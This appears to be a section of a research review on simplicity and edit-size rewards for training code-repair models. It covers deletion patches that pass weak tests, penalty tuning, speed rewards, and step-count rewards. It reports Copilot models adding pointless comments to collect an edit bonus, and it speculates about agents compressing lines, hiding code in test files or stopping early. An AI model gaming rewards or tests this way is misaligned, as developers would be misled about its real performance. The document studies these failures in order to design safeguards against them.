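Most of the passing patches, including all the correct ones, amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues (2015) then built Kali, a system that can only remove or skip code. According to *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019), Kali found at least as many correct patches as the other three systems. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) recommends Kali for detecting weak tests but doesn't consider it a repair technique.

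*A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) examined patches for 52 builds by a Java version of Kali. It found a correct patch for only two, and attributed 24 of the failures to tests that check too little. In one case, a test failed because a web server didn't return the expected status code. The patch deleted the line that attaches headers to the request. This produced the expected status code, and the test didn't check the headers.

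These systems deleted code without any reward for simplicity. Whether such a reward would lead to more deletion depends on what it measures. A penalty on program length favours deleting a faulty line over correcting it. A penalty on changed lines treats the two alike, since each changes one line. A penalty on changed tokens favours the correction if only one token in the line is wrong.

Results from DirectFix, a system by Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury (2015), support a preference for simplicity. DirectFix searches for the simplest repair that preserves the structure of the faulty program. Its repairs caused fewer failures on tests it hadn't used than those of SemFix, an earlier system that didn't look for the simplest repair. The edit penalties for language models also often raised the success rate while shrinking the edits. A preference for small changes can help choose between plausible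 repairs, but it can't make up for a test that a deletion can pass.

Better tests are the safeguard. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* describes an experiment on 998 bugs in which GenProg and RSRepair found patches using one set of tests and the researchers judged them with another. Test suites that ran more of the program led to better patches. In another experiment, automatically generated tests helped against patches that break working features.

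### A penalty that is too strong

Training with a strong penalty has slightly reduced performance. When Ke and colleagues raised their penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.25, Pass@1 on Python repairs fell by 2.4 points. That is about four of the 164 bugs in the test set, so the drop may be partly chance.

The stronger penalty didn't produce smaller edits either. About 88% of the passing repairs were minimal, compared with 90% under the weaker penalty. A third run used a coefficient of 0.2 and also applied the penalty to bugs that the model solved only half the time. That raised the share of minimal edits to 94% but lowered Pass@1 to 85.06%. Five attempts per bug raised the success rate only to 85.36%, so the model must have succeeded or failed on nearly the same bugs every time.

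Ke and colleagues note that the best settings depend on the dataset's difficulty, and they have no automatic way to find those settings. A team that moves from short functions to repositories would have to tune the coefficient again.

The penalty also has to suit the size of the task. Under Ke and colleagues' edit cost, changing 1 line out of 3 counts the same as changing 10 out of 30, though they acknowledge that the second change is probably more work for a maintainer. CROCODIL's comparison with the developer's edit is a better guide to how much a task requires. It would work best if failed attempts earned no reward, but in CROCODIL they could still earn some.

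### Two goals in one reward

A simplicity reward gives training a second goal besides correctness. The most thorough study of how to combine two goals concerns speed. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, trained models to write programs for contest problems that were both correct and fast. These are results for Qwen 2.5 7B, where "fast" means among the faster half of human solutions:

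| Reward | Correct | Correct and fast |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9% | 20.6% |
| Paid only if correct and fast | 46.2% | 31.3% |
| Part for correctness, the rest only if also fast | 47.6% | 29.8% |
| Separate scores for correctness and speed, added up | 35.8% | 25.4% |
| Correctness and speed as separate training tasks | 30.3% | 21.8% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% |

When the scores for correctness and speed are added, a fast program that gives wrong answers still gets some reward, and correctness drops by 11 points. Adding a score for small size would be worse, because an empty program is the shortest possible. Robeyns and Aitchison's code-quality reward also added its scores, and their smallest model became less correct.

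Rewarding speed only when a program is correct avoids most of this loss, but not all. In one variant, Chambon and colleagues scaled the reward for correct programs according to running time, and correctness still fell to about 43%. In another, they set strict time limits based on human solutions. Correctness dropped by 17% to 27% in relative terms, and in many groups every attempt failed, so the model could learn nothing from those groups. A tight limit on patch size could have the same effect.

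Timing is also noisy, since the same program can run faster or slower depending on how busy the computer is. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can turn one random fluctuation into a large update, so Chambon and colleagues left out this step. They also used larger training batches, which improved correctness by 10% to 25%, and discarded attempts that were more than 30 training steps old.

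A program can measure patch size exactly, so noise is less of a problem. But the division still exaggerates trivial differences, as it does in EA-GRPO when every repair passes. Leaving it out would be a sensible precaution for simplicity rewards too, although the experiments with speed don't prove that it would help.

### Gaming a count

A model can often change the number a reward measures without improving the code. GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions predict a programmer's next edit. One suggestion can contain edits in several places, so the editor can show the second edit as soon as the programmer accepts the first. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes an attempt to encourage multi-edit suggestions with a bonus. In one version, two edits added 0.1 to the reward, three or more added 0.2, and a single edit subtracted 0.1. The bonus applied only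 if a judging model had scored the suggestion at least 0.7 for quality.

| | Nine models trained with a bonus | Nine models without |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of edits | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| Median acceptance rate | 30.7% | 34.4% |
| Median rate of invalid edits | 0.73% | 0.56% |

The models had learned to add pointless edits, such as trivial comments, to collect the bonus. This behaviour is stronger evidence than the figures, because the groups with and without the bonus also differed in other ways. One measure, the median rejection rate, was better with the bonus (21.6%) than without it (23.0%).

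A model could game a simplicity reward, which favours fewer edits, just as it could game Copilot's bonus for making more. To reduce its line count, it could put several statements on one line or delete useful comments. One safeguard is to standardise the formatting and ignore comments before counting lines, as Zhu and colleagues did. The quality threshold didn't prevent gaming in Copilot, presumably because a good suggestion with one pointless comment can still score above 0.7. Copilot's developers removed the bonus and left the number of edits to the judging model.

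The Copilot report also compares 12 models to see whether training should penalise edits that are correct but inefficient, such as deleting a line and adding it back unchanged. Models trained without this penalty generally did better on a code-completion test. The report suggests that redundant edits may help a model consider where a change belongs. This comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect either, but it is another reason to measure only the final patch.

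### Losing code that people want

A simplicity reward could discourage tests, documentation, input checks and refactoring, because they all add or change lines. No training experiment has measured this effect, but existing data show what could be lost.

A penalty on every added line would fall mainly on tests and documentation, which made up most of the extra edits that Goel and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified. The agents' tests are worth keeping because they caught over two thirds of the planted bugs, including some that the benchmark's own tests missed. They caught 73.2% of the bugs in code that the task required, compared with 31.2% of those in unneeded code.

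The simplest safeguard is to leave test files out of the count. An agent could then try to hide ordinary code in a test file, but the patch would lose that code and fail if the grader restores the original test files before running the hidden tests, as SWE-bench does. Documentation can be exempt too, since it doesn't affect how the program runs.

Input checks are harder to exempt because they are also a common form of unnecessary code. Of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues examined, only 11% were checks that did nothing or repeated another check. Removing any of the other blocks could remove something a user relies on. Hidden tests with missing, empty or malformed inputs would reward agents for including useful checks.

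A simplicity reward might also teach a model to stop too early. Copilot's developers suspected their model of stopping early when some suggestions turned out short, although they hadn't used a simplicity reward. They added a judging model that rejects incomplete code, such as a function header without a body or a test that doesn't check anything. Their report doesn't measure the judge's effect separately, but a similar check could accompany a simplicity reward where tests are scarce.

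Edit penalties in particular discourage refactoring. In the SlopCodeBench program that reads seven options by hand, each option takes four lines. Adding an eighth in the same style changes four lines, while replacing all the branches with a helper function deletes 28 lines and adds new ones. An edit penalty favours the eighth copy, even though the helper would make the program shorter and later changes easier. One remedy is to measure the whole program after several requests instead of each edit. Another is to compare the edit with the developer's, which allows a large change when the developer also refactored.

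### Rewards for fewer steps

Some rewards favour finishing a task quickly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Turbo Harness*, trained a small model to adapt the harness to each task, while the coding model itself stayed the same. On coding tasks, the small model's reward depends on the number of steps $s$ that the coding model takes, with a limit of 40:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{s}{80} & \text{if the patch resolves the issue} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

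A successful patch earns a reward of 0.9 after 8 steps and 0.7 after 24. With Gemini 3.7 Flash on one set of bugs, the average number of steps was 8.7, down from 23.1 when using one harness for all tasks, and the pass rate rose from 70.7% to 88.0%.

A reward like this may reduce reuse, though Zhang and colleagues didn't measure that. Looking for an existing helper takes several steps, while writing a new one may take only a single step. If the search takes four extra steps, it lowers the reward by 0.05. Either solution would pass the tests, so an agent could learn to skip the search.

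There is some evidence against this. In RepoReuse, reading less barely reduced reuse, but those agents could pick up calls from their own earlier files, which an agent new to a project doesn't have. The harness model in *Turbo Harness* also sometimes allowed more reading. For one Django bug, it allowed 10–15 steps for understanding the code instead of 5–10, and more time for the fix, and the agent solved the bug in all three runs instead of one. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, the average number of steps rose slightly, from 18.8 to 20.4.

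In these cases, the extra steps may have raised the chance of success enough to outweigh the penalty for taking them. Steps spent on reusing code often don't, since a duplicate helper can pass the same tests. A safer reward would either exempt steps that only search or read from the penalty, or add a separate reward for calling existing functions.

### Comparing the safeguards

The username patch shows what each safeguard contributes. Suppose a passing patch earns 1, a failing one earns 0, and every changed line costs 0.02. At first, the hidden tests try only the English-letter check, and each column after the first adds one safeguard to those before it:

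| Attempt | Changed lines | Penalty on every attempt | Penalty only after success | Test files exempt | Tests for both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails after a real attempt | 10 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrects only the English-letter check | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Corrects both checks | 4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Corrects both and adds tests | 14 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
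| Corrects both and handles missing names | 8 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Penalising only successful patches means an agent no longer loses reward for trying and failing. Exempting test files lets it write tests without losing reward. But the half-finished fix still scores highest until the hidden tests cover both checks. Improving the hidden tests takes the most work of the three changes, but nothing else in the table corrects this error.

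On larger tasks, a fixed penalty per line can still make a correct fix score worse than a failed one. A fix that needs 60 lines would score 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. If the penalty is instead 0.08 times the ratio of the patch's length to the developer's, a correct patch as long as the developer's scores 0.92 whether it has 4 lines or 60. This requires a developer patch for every training task, and any unneeded code in that patch makes the penalty for each line too small.

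The safeguards don't determine whether the agent should handle missing names. The 0.08 penalty for the extra four lines is right unless a user needs them, and the reward can account for that need only if someone writes a test for it.
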